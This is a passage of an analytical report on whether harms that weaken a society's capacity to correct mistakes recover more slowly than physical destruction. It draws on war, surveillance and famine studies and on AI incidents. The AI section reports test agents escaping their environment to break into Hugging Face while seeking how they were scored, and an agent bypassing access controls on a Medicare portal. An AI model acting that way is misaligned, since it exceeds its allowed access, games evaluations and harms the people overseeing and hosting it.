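| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning possible | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
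| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

According to Gans, when adoption is reversible, a planner who would otherwise refuse should adopt everywhere to find out whether AI is harmful. Irreversibility gives an optimistic planner reason to be more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one reason to adopt partially. Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic planner should slow down when adoption is irreversible and learning requires only time.

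His case for speed seems right for harms such as a tutoring program that teaches bad algebra, because more pupils means more teachers who might notice. It is weaker for harms to a society's ability to correct its mistakes. Suppose AI summaries take readers from local newspapers, and the newspapers lay off their reporters. Wider use then leaves fewer reporters to cover the harm, so the public may become less likely to discover it. Placing a harm in the reversible column also assumes that somebody will withdraw the technology once they know it is harmful.

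A small trial is a good compromise only if it is informative. Suppose nobody can stop the earlier project once it has started. A trial at one-tenth scale is worth 4 units if it always reveals the harm, but −0.5 units if it reveals the harm only one time in ten, as in Gans's model. After a trial with no sign of harm, the project would still have a 47% chance of being harmful, which is too high to justify expanding it.

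*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. It studies a regulator who knows no more than the developer, and a developer who may ignore some of the harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can expand and revising the cap as new information arrives. Restraint is useful because it keeps open the option of halting later. But a country has that option only while its regulator can interpret new information correctly and enforce a lower cap.

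### What an analyst can estimate

Correction speed is the easiest input to measure. Court files, product recalls and audit reports show how long known mistakes lasted, which gives a rough value for c. The estimate will usually be too high, because these files leave out mistakes that nobody found. In 2008, for instance, the Horizon convictions would have appeared in official records as successful theft prosecutions. Planting known errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci suggest for AI reviewers, avoids this problem, though it works better for benefit decisions than for wrongful convictions.

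An analyst can use compensation payments to estimate the cost of a typical mistake, and contracts and the condition of old equipment to estimate the chance that an industry can't switch back. Quasi-option value is harder to estimate. The OECD found few attempts to measure it, with differing results on how much it matters. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that it justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions of valuation. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the implied cost of giving up the chance to learn first was more than 75% of what they would pay.

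The chance that a new technology is disastrous is mostly a matter of judgement. To allow for lesser disasters, Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts. They concede a "huge amount of uncertainty" about their inputs. The discount rate is partly an ethical choice, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a recovery threshold in advance.

An analyst who can't estimate a number may still be able to work out how large it would have to be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this for the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in terms of catastrophe risk. In one scenario, regulators promise both to cap the monthly risk from AI and to delay development by no more than a year. At the assumed productivity, researchers would need at least 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough, and they have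 at most 30. Regulators can therefore keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. Officials can debate whether that is plausible without agreeing on an exact figure.

The same approach works for the project that might lose 30 units. An official who can't say whether q is 45% or 60% can still approve it, because both are above one third. If the estimates run from 20% to 50%, the official should find out more about the institutions before starting.

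Some conclusions don't depend on the particular numbers. In the backlog model, a drop in c always does more than twice as much harm if it lasts twice as long, and some of the harm always comes after the repair. In the project model, a lower chance of acting on bad news always reduces the value of a project that might do harm. But whether a capacity-reducing harm is worse than a one-off disaster does depend on the numbers, specifically how large the disaster is and how long the damage to institutions lasts. The estimate is most fragile when it includes a recovery threshold, because a small change in A can then turn a slow recovery into a slow collapse. Only historical evidence can establish whether countries behave that way.

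## Fourth step: compare the estimate with the historical record

If the distinction between value-destroying and capacity-reducing harms is sound, places that lost buildings and people but kept their institutions should have recovered fairly quickly, while places that lost trust, honest news or the freedom to criticise should have recovered slowly or not at all. Researchers have studied both kinds of place, but nearly always separately.

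### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombers destroyed much of urban Japan in the last five months of the Second World War. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tests whether this permanently changed the relative sizes of 303 Japanese cities. It compares each city's growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960, and uses the numbers of buildings destroyed and people killed per resident to isolate the part of the wartime change that bombing caused.

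In their analysis, a coefficient of zero would mean that bombed cities regained none of the population they had lost, and −1 would mean they regained all of it. The estimate was −1.05. But the bombers may have hit fast-growing cities harder, in which case part of the rebound would have happened anyway. Once Davis and Weinstein allowed for prewar growth, the coefficient was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. So a city that bombing had shrunk by 10% relative to the others had regained about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government rebuilding grants explain very little of this recovery. In the four worst-hit cities, they accounted for less than one percentage point of growth, while the populations grew by 55% to 96%.

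The study's main weakness is that it measures relative population, so the coefficient would look the same if the war had made every Japanese city equally poor. Most of the missing people had also fled rather than died, and they may have just gone home. Davis and Weinstein reply that returning residents can't explain why Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their prewar growth trends, since by their figures the bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's.

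*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a later study of Hiroshima, used data on individual city blocks and found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of business within five years. The site's observable natural advantages don't explain why. Perhaps shopkeepers went back because they expected everyone else to. If so, a city whose people had stopped expecting each other to return might have recovered less well.

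### Bombed districts and bombed villages in Vietnam

Japan was already an industrial country, so Vietnam is a harder test. Vietnam was among the world's fifteen poorest countries when its war ended, and the United States had dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it used in all of the Second World War. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, matched American military records to later living standards in 584 districts. Since the air force didn't choose its targets at random, they used each district's distance from the 17th parallel to predict how heavily it was bombed. Foreign diplomats had made that line the border between North and South in 1954, for reasons that had little to do with local economies.

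They estimated that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. In that year, 41% of people were poor. Heavily bombed provinces still seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster. In 2023 the two economists published *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* because they had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. They say the correction leaves the main findings largely unchanged.

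State investment helped the recovery. In 1985 the more heavily bombed half of the provinces received 50% more of it per head than the other half. Miguel and Roland think a "reasonably capable government" is usually enough to keep a damaged region from staying poor. They also note that comparing districts with each other can't show how much poorer the war left the country as a whole. If less damaged districts paid to rebuild the rest, all of them could have ended up equally worse off.

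Districts may also be too large to show the damage. Le Thy Ha (2026), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts*, studied 213 villages in the south. American planners gave each village a security score and rounded it, and villages just below a cut-off were bombed more than almost identical villages just above it. In villages with average bombing, incomes in 2018 were more than 50% lower than they would otherwise have been, even among people born after the war.

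That number is doubtful because the sample is small and the rounding rule predicts bombing only weakly, especially in the older group. The coefficient for all ages together implies a loss of about 38%, which is oddly below the figure for either age group alone. Le Thy Ha found a loss of between 6% and 9% using Miguel and Roland's district data. Even the smaller figures suggest that some places hadn't fully recovered after four decades, which weakens the usual view that Vietnam recovered completely.

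The village study also shows that bombing did more than destroy value. It weakened village administration and made primary schools harder to reach, and both explain a small part of the later losses. Vietnam rebuilt under a one-party state that nobody could vote out, so fast rebuilding evidently doesn't require removability. Rebuilding mostly tests the last of the five stages of correction, because a collapsed bridge is easy to see, its cause is obvious, and the government wants it rebuilt.

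### What informers left behind in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, nearly one for every hundred people. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on colleagues, friends and neighbours. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) found that places with more informers had lower trust and worse economic results long after reunification.

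East Germany's government made nearly all policy centrally, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory. Two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border might therefore have had similar economies but different numbers of informers. The researchers compared such counties using a long-running household survey, assigning people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

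In the 2019 working-paper version, Lichter and colleagues report that one standard deviation more informers, which is more than a third of the average density, reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation in surveys from 2003 and 2008. That would move a typical person from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile. Income was lower by €84 a month. People were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote, and a society relies on both political interest and voting to correct its mistakes.

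After 13 to 18 years, about as long as Japanese cities took to regain their size, some of the damage from informers remained. But the effect on trust is modest, and trust is only one part of correction capacity. East Germans voted freely in March 1990 and came under West German courts that October. The institutions returned within a year of the Wall's fall, even though the habits that help them work did not. The study can't detect harm that surveillance did equally to all East Germans, so it may understate the total harm.

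Income is the only outcome measured in both this study and the Vietnamese village study, and the comparison does not support the idea that destroyed value recovers faster. By Le Thy Ha's estimate, bombed villages lost a far larger share of income than heavily watched East German counties did. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the question, but the income data do not favour a sharp divide.

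### Famines that nobody could report

Evidence from famines concerns a different claim, that a mistake does more damage when people can't point it out. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people in the countryside. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, a 2015 paper by the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, explains why regions that grew more food per head had higher death rates during the famine, although they had lower ones in normal years.

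The paper traces this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota from past harvests and took a larger share from productive regions. In an invented example, two villages each need 100 sacks to survive. One usually grows 200 and the other 120, so the state takes 100 and 20, which leaves both with enough. Then both harvests fall by 15%, to 170 and 102, but the quotas stay the same. The productive village keeps 70 sacks and the poorer one 82. If officials had cut the quotas to 70 and 2, each village would have kept the 100 sacks it needed.

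Meng, Qian and Yared used provincial records of grain and deaths, and checked the pattern against the size of each birth cohort in the 1990 census. They estimate that the rigid quotas account for roughly a third to two fifths of the deaths. The main weakness is the data, since officials exaggerated harvests at the time and statisticians had to reconstruct the figures later. The estimate also leaves most of the deaths to be explained by other causes. For example, James Kung and Shuo Chen argued in 2011 that ambitious provincial leaders took extra grain to win promotion.

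The government could have learned of the mistake much sooner. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies behind the shortage. Mao Zedong dismissed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet after a campaign against people with similar views. The famine was largely a shielded harm, because China had no free press or opposition before it began. The purge was a capacity-reducing harm that made the famine worse. Yet the leadership eventually cut the quotas and imported grain, and the famine was over by 1962. A one-party state corrected its error without outside force, but only after tens of millions of people had probably died.

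The economist Amartya Sen drew a general rule from such cases, claiming in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He reasoned that famines are fairly cheap to prevent if a government acts early, that a free press reports where people are going hungry, and that elections give the government a strong reason to respond. His favourite comparison was between China and independent India, which has had nothing like the Bengal famine of 1943 under British rule.

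Critics have found cases that seem to contradict the rule. Olivier Rubin's *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009) discusses Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. All had elected governments and food crises that killed people, and Niger's president publicly denied that his country had a famine. A defender of the rule can reply that these crises were small next to China's, or that the democracies weren't functioning well. The first reply is reasonable, but the second risks making the rule true by definition, because any democracy that lets people starve would then not count as a functioning one.

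Sen himself gave the best reason to doubt that even a free press protects people well against slow, familiar harms. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it meant more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused in total. A reporter can photograph a starving village, but a child who dies of diarrhoea after years of poor food rarely makes the news.

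A more precise test comes from within India. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess's *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002) compared how much 16 states increased food distribution and disaster relief after bad harvests or floods between 1958 and 1992. For a shock of a given size, 1% higher newspaper circulation was associated with about 2.4% more public food distribution and 5.5% more relief spending. Newspapers in local languages seemed to matter most.

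States with more newspaper readers differ from others in many ways, which the researchers tried to account for by using patterns of newspaper ownership. They also measured government spending rather than survival. Still, all 16 states had elections, so the result makes it less likely that Sen's comparison reflects only other differences between India and China. It also suggests that elections correct more mistakes when more voters read newspapers.

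### How often countries turn back

If damage to correcting institutions usually entrenched itself, countries that became more autocratic would seldom recover. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and four colleagues counted how often they do. Using a yearly index of electoral democracy from 1900 to 2023, they found 102 "U-turns", in which a substantial decline is soon followed by a substantial improvement. About 52% of all declines became U-turns, rising to 73% over the last 30 years. Democracy returned to at least its earlier level in 90% of the U-turns, which means nearly half of all declines since 1900 ended in full recovery.

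This is the strongest evidence against a sharp divide, but the count is generous in one respect. It includes dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed, and a return to mild dictatorship doesn't restore removability. The count also includes some reversals that foreign intervention brought about.

Researchers disagree about how long the recoveries last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, also from 2025, Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr concluded that nearly nine in ten recent recoveries were short-lived, usually failing within about five years. Part of the disagreement is over how long to follow a country after it recovers. A country that recovers, holds two fair elections and then backslides again is a success in one study and a failure in the other. In sorting harms, it counts as partly both, because the damage didn't lock itself in but whatever made the country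 vulnerable was still there, much as in a shielded harm.

*How Democracies Prevail*, an earlier study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues from 2021, suggests that acting early is valuable. It found that only about one in five democracies avoids breaking down once it starts to decline. This is compatible with the number of U-turns, since a country can lose its democracy and regain it later. The study also associates strong judicial limits on the executive with better odds, but the correlation doesn't show whether courts protect democracy or sturdier democracies tend to have better courts.

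### When outsiders do the correcting

West Germany and Japan, often cited as proof that a country can recover from almost anything, recovered only after foreign armies removed their rulers. By 1945 both had lost their free press, opposition parties and independent courts. Within a decade both held competitive elections, under institutions that foreign occupiers had helped rebuild. In Germany the Western occupiers licensed new newspapers and oversaw the constitution of 1949. American officials in Tokyo drafted Japan's postwar constitution in about a week in February 1946.

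East Germany shows how much depended on who the outsiders were. It shared West Germany's history up to and including the defeat of 1945, but the Soviet Union helped to install another dictatorship there, which lasted four decades. More generally, Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) that foreign powers that overthrow a government rarely produce a democracy unless conditions such as wealth already favour one. Germany and Japan already had industry and people who remembered parliamentary politics.

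These cases are evidence against calling any national harm permanent. They are much weaker evidence about whether a society can recover alone, and the recoveries depended on outsiders with working institutions, the power to intervene and decent intentions. A harm that affected every powerful country at once would leave no such outsiders.

They also complicate the comparison that began this step. Japanese cities regained their size in a country where occupiers had just replaced the government. Japan therefore isn't a clean example of destroyed value with intact institutions, because it had suffered both kinds of harm and received help with both. In Vietnam, the institutions that mattered for rebuilding had survived, and they belonged to the side that won the war. Miguel and Roland warn that countries whose states collapsed, such as Somalia, seldom keep the records needed for such a study.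 The published recoveries therefore come disproportionately from countries whose governments could count their populations.

### Why nobody has compared the two harms directly

The studies can't be compared directly because they measure different things. There is no way to convert a change in a city's share of the national population into a change in trust in strangers. The initial losses also differ. Nobody knows how many informers would do as much damage as one firebombing, so a slower recovery from one may only mean that the initial damage was greater. Wars, purges and famines also tend to happen together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

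A fair test would need about 200 similar towns in one country. Floods would destroy homes in 50 of them, another 50 would lose their newspaper and audit office, 50 would suffer both losses, and 50 would suffer neither. Chance, or something close to it, would decide which towns fell into each group. All the towns would get the same outside help, and researchers would follow them for at least 20 years. The most useful comparison would be between the flooded towns that kept their auditors and those that lost them. If correction capacity matters as much as the theory implies, the flooded towns without auditors should waste more of the rebuilding money and take longer to discover the waste.

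The researchers would also have to measure correction itself, before and after. They could follow the example of Brazil, where the federal government chose towns by lottery, audited their spending and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan showed in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) that voters then punished corrupt mayors, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. Repeating such audits would show how long similar mistakes last in each town, without relying on the local institutions whose health is in question.

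No government would close newspapers for an experiment, but researchers could approximate one by studying towns hit by storms soon after their local paper failed. Papers fail for commercial reasons that may have little to do with the towns they cover. Researchers could therefore compare how honestly and quickly these towns rebuild with how storm-hit towns that still have a paper do.

### How much the record supports

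The best-supported part of the theory is that silencing people who notice a mistake can make it far more deadly. China's famine is the clearest case, and the Indian evidence points the same way on a smaller scale. There is weaker support for the claim that societies are slow to recover their ability to correct mistakes. Lichter and colleagues show that surveillance left traces for nearly two decades, but bombing may have left traces for four decades. On present evidence, an analyst shouldn't assume that lost wealth returns quickly, or that a lost ability to correct mistakes returns slowly, without looking at what survived in the particular place.

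There is even less support for a recovery threshold. Thresholds like those in the earlier model imply that a system can settle in more than one state, and economists have looked for this in bombed cities. Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and found no sign of it. Even particular industries tended to return to the same cities. Miguel and Roland mention later work on German cities that did find signs of multiple stable states. But both results concern the location of people and factories, and courts and newspapers may behave differently.

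For political institutions, the evidence is mostly a few extreme cases. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. A country below a threshold would look like this. Spain under Franco might have looked similar in 1960, yet it held free elections in 1977, two years after he died. If thresholds exist, either Spain was never below its own, or countries can sometimes recover from below one without an invasion.

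Researchers could use the data on U-turns to test whether there is a threshold. If there is, the chance of a reversal from within should drop sharply rather than gradually once a decline passes a certain depth. They would have to leave out reversals caused by foreign intervention and follow each recovery for longer than five years.

Until somebody does this, an analyst should estimate the harm from losing the ability to notice and undo mistakes at least twice, once for a lapse of about ten years and once for a loss that lasts for generations, because the historical record contains many examples of both. Treating every loss as permanent would overstate the danger in perhaps half of cases, but an analyst who always assumed recovery would miss the cases that matter most. When the two estimates lead to different decisions, the analyst should look for evidence about the particular country, such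 as whether judges can still rule against the government and whether anyone outside the country could help.

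## AI-related attacks, accidents and polluted information

Researchers and officials attribute dozens of harms to AI. This section applies the test to four of them: cyber intrusions, engineered diseases, mass-produced text and persuasion, and the loss of human expertise. The intrusions come first because two in 2026 left unusually detailed timelines, and both involved the same company's AI.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

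In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation.

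OpenAI had said that the models were looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how it was scored, a difference that matters to anyone designing the next test.

The other intrusion did less damage but took much longer to become public. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister released in November at a senator's request. The news took 97 days to reach the public, counted in Australian time.

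| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody, though OpenAI may have found out shortly before 12 August |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, once staff had read its email, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office and security officials as well |

OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

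The two cases went differently mainly because different parties held the evidence. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems. The Australian government didn't detect the intrusion, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI, much like Fujitsu in the Horizon affair, held the records that would reveal its own system's fault. No law required it to share them. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. Unlike the Post Office, OpenAI looked for the fault and reported it, although it did so late.

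According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a review of its models' behaviour that it began after the July attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, the Australian government might still not know about the Medicare intrusion. There may well be other intrusions that nobody has found.

The two victims differ less if one counts from the first sign of trouble. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that OpenAI's agents began probing Hugging Face on 13 May, about nine weeks before its public alert. If that is right, Hugging Face was quick to notice the main attack but missed the earlier probing for longer than OpenAI took to find the Medicare intrusion.

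OpenAI has since apologised and added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in ways it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the published text only asks the government to "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

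The government hasn't published the review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That may be justified, but without the review, outsiders can't check why nobody in government noticed the intrusion, or whether the review found "really good cybersecurity protections in place", as the deputy prime minister said.

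Both intrusions were value-destroying. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, according to Cross, and Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare intrusion minor. Neither left a court, newspaper or parliament less able to do its job. The Medicare intrusion was also a shielded harm until September, because the outdated portal and the lack of a duty to report both existed before the agent's intrusion.

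The classification would change if intruders destroyed or altered the evidence that investigators need, such as court files, audit records or an AI company's own logs, or if intrusions came faster than people could investigate them. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. HeadTopics gives no source for his figures. If the 10-hour figure is roughly right, an attacker who had found the flaw when OpenAI sent its email could have exploited it a full day before anyone in the agency read the warning.

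Defenders can work at the same speed. In October, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites down to patch them.

### Engineered pathogens

A disease engineered with AI's help could kill far more people than any cyberattack so far, yet in most scenarios the survivors would still have working institutions. Hospitals would notice the outbreak, and nearly everyone would want to end it. Society would probably struggle most to trace the cause. Scientists still disagree about the origin of the virus behind COVID-19, and whoever released an engineered virus would try to hide its origin. A government that doesn't know where a virus came from can still treat patients, but it will find it hard to prevent the next release.

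The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with the practical work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

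The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering beginners or more than doubling their chances of success.

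The trial's result is mildly reassuring about 2025 but is weak evidence about the present. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. The trial also tested beginners working alone, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a well-funded team.

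Whether a pandemic would reduce correction capacity depends on its scale, and the risk of losing every member of a small group of specialists rises much faster than the death toll. Suppose a country has three people who can identify an unfamiliar virus, and their deaths are independent. If a pandemic kills 2% of the population, the chance that all three die is less than one in 100,000 (0.02^3). If it kills a third, the chance is about 4%. The real figures would be higher, since colleagues infect one another. A country with three hundred such specialists would almost certainly keep some, but one that had let their numbers dwindle in good years might lose them all.

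A smaller pandemic can still do lasting damage through the government's response. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. It also made spreading falsehoods that hindered the response a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law against falsehoods added a capacity-reducing harm to the value-destroying harm of the virus, because it discouraged people who would notice a mistake, such as doctors who doubted the official figures, from speaking to reporters.

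An engineered pandemic is thus value-destroying up to some scale that nobody can specify, and capacity-reducing beyond it.

### Cheap claims and expensive checks

AI has made complaints, comments and reports much easier to write, but people still have to check most of them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that public offices have long relied on the effort of writing to keep submissions down to a number their staff can read. Many agencies must by law process whatever arrives, so too many submissions can slow them down even if every one is honest.

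Checking identities would solve only part of this problem. Officials used to treat a long, careful letter as a sign that its writer cared about the issue, but AI now lets anyone produce one in seconds. A regulator could confirm that 5,000 real people sent such letters and still not know how many of them felt strongly.

After the American election of 2020, activists sent so many requests for public records that officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. AI lets one person send as many requests as previously took an organised campaign.

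In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against proposed rules on gas appliances. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had used an AI-powered campaign platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named as commenters, some said they had written nothing. The board rejected the rules seven to five. The comments may not have decided the vote, since the rules also had many real opponents, but board members had no quick way to tell how many opponents were real.

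Academic peer review, in which experts check each other's work before publication, has a similar problem. Pangram Labs estimated that AI wrote 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for a leading machine-learning conference scheduled for 2026. Pangram sells AI-detection software, so it benefits from alarming results, and such software makes mistakes. But even if the true share were half that, thousands of researchers would have had one fewer human reviewer than they thought.

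By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases in which someone had relied on material that AI had invented, often references to judgments that don't exist. The collection includes only cases where somebody noticed, usually a judge or an opposing lawyer. Courts are fairly well protected because the other side has a reason to check each reference and a lawyer who knows how. A planning office or a benefits agency often has nobody with either the reason or the skill to check.

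A flood of submissions matters less if the institution can filter it well. Suppose an ombudsman's staff receive 1,000 complaints a month and can read them all, and 50 reveal a serious official mistake. AI then raises the total to 20,000, with the same 50 among them. If staff read a random 1,000, they will find two or three of the 50 on average.

Now the office buys an AI filter that keeps 90% of the serious complaints and removes 95% of the rest. That leaves about 1,040 complaints. If staff read 1,000 of them, they will find about 43 of the 50 serious ones. The filter solves most of the problem, provided it is that accurate. But if the complaints it removes come mostly from people who write poorly or in a second language, the office may stop hearing from the people its mistakes hurt most. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a similar point, and add that offices may instead respond with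 complex forms or fees for faster service, which would also favour people with money and time.

AI has made it both harder and easier for the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, to learn about mistakes in their code. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg used to pay people who reported security flaws. By 2025 only about one report in twenty described a real flaw, partly because so many people were sending in plausible nonsense from chatbots, and he ended the payments in January 2026. But in autumn 2025 a researcher who had used AI tools carefully sent him a list of problems that led to dozens of fixes. Stenberg could tell the real problems from the nonsense because he knew the code extremely well.

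### Does persuasion stop voters from correcting mistakes?

Information floods affect the early stages of correction, while persuasion affects what people do with the information they get. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more striking because people in an experiment may say they have changed their minds without acting on it.

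Persuasion doesn't in itself reduce a society's capacity to correct its mistakes, since every reformer has to persuade somebody to correct one. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

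It also matters whether persuasive AI favours true claims, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Some of the same researchers had tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that trains a model only to win votes may therefore get one that misleads voters, even if nobody asked it to lie.

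Experiments also guarantee a chatbot an audience, while in a real campaign it has to compete with everything else on a voter's phone, and rival campaigns can build their own. If both main parties have equally persuasive systems, much of the effect on the election result may cancel out. If only the government has one, or if it can stop its critics from using theirs, voters may never seriously consider that the government has made a mistake.

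Sceptics can point to the elections of 2024, when many people expected a wave of fakes. That January, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Investigators in several states had to trace the caller, but the calls had no clear effect on the result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year, though Meta has an interest in a low figure.

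This is good evidence that AI fakes did little to change votes in 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2026. Most of those fakes were recordings and images that the same people could have faked before AI, whereas the systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested answer each person's objections in conversation. Vote counts also don't measure slower damage. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) argue that attention should now move to longer-term risks, such as economic trends further weakening sources of trustworthy information.

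There are early signs of how that might happen. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. Searches that trigger a summary may differ from other searches, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap, and most of the lost clicks would not have gone to newspapers. But a local paper that depends on advertising can't afford to lose many readers.

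On current evidence, synthetic text is capacity-reducing but not self-entrenching. It slows the offices that hear complaints and the experts who check claims, but both can still change their rules, as Stenberg did. It would become self-entrenching where newsrooms close for lack of readers and nothing replaces them, because residents would have no easy way to learn what they were missing.

An office can test whether the damage is getting worse by resubmitting a few real past complaints under ordinary names each month and measuring what share reach someone who can act. If that share holds steady while submissions multiply, the filters are working and the harm is smaller than it looks.

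### When experts get out of practice

People who rely on AI for a task may lose the skill to do it, or to notice when the AI does it badly. The best-known medical evidence comes from four centres in Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the centres adopted AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the months after.

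The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention, and so done worse without it. But the study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients or the doctors' workloads may have differed in ways that the analysis couldn't fully adjust for. It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The loss would be much more serious if doctors never regained their old performance than if they recovered after a month without AI.

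Learners may be more vulnerable than people who already have a skill. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), from research at Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users weren't significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code, so the loss seems to depend partly on how people use the assistant.

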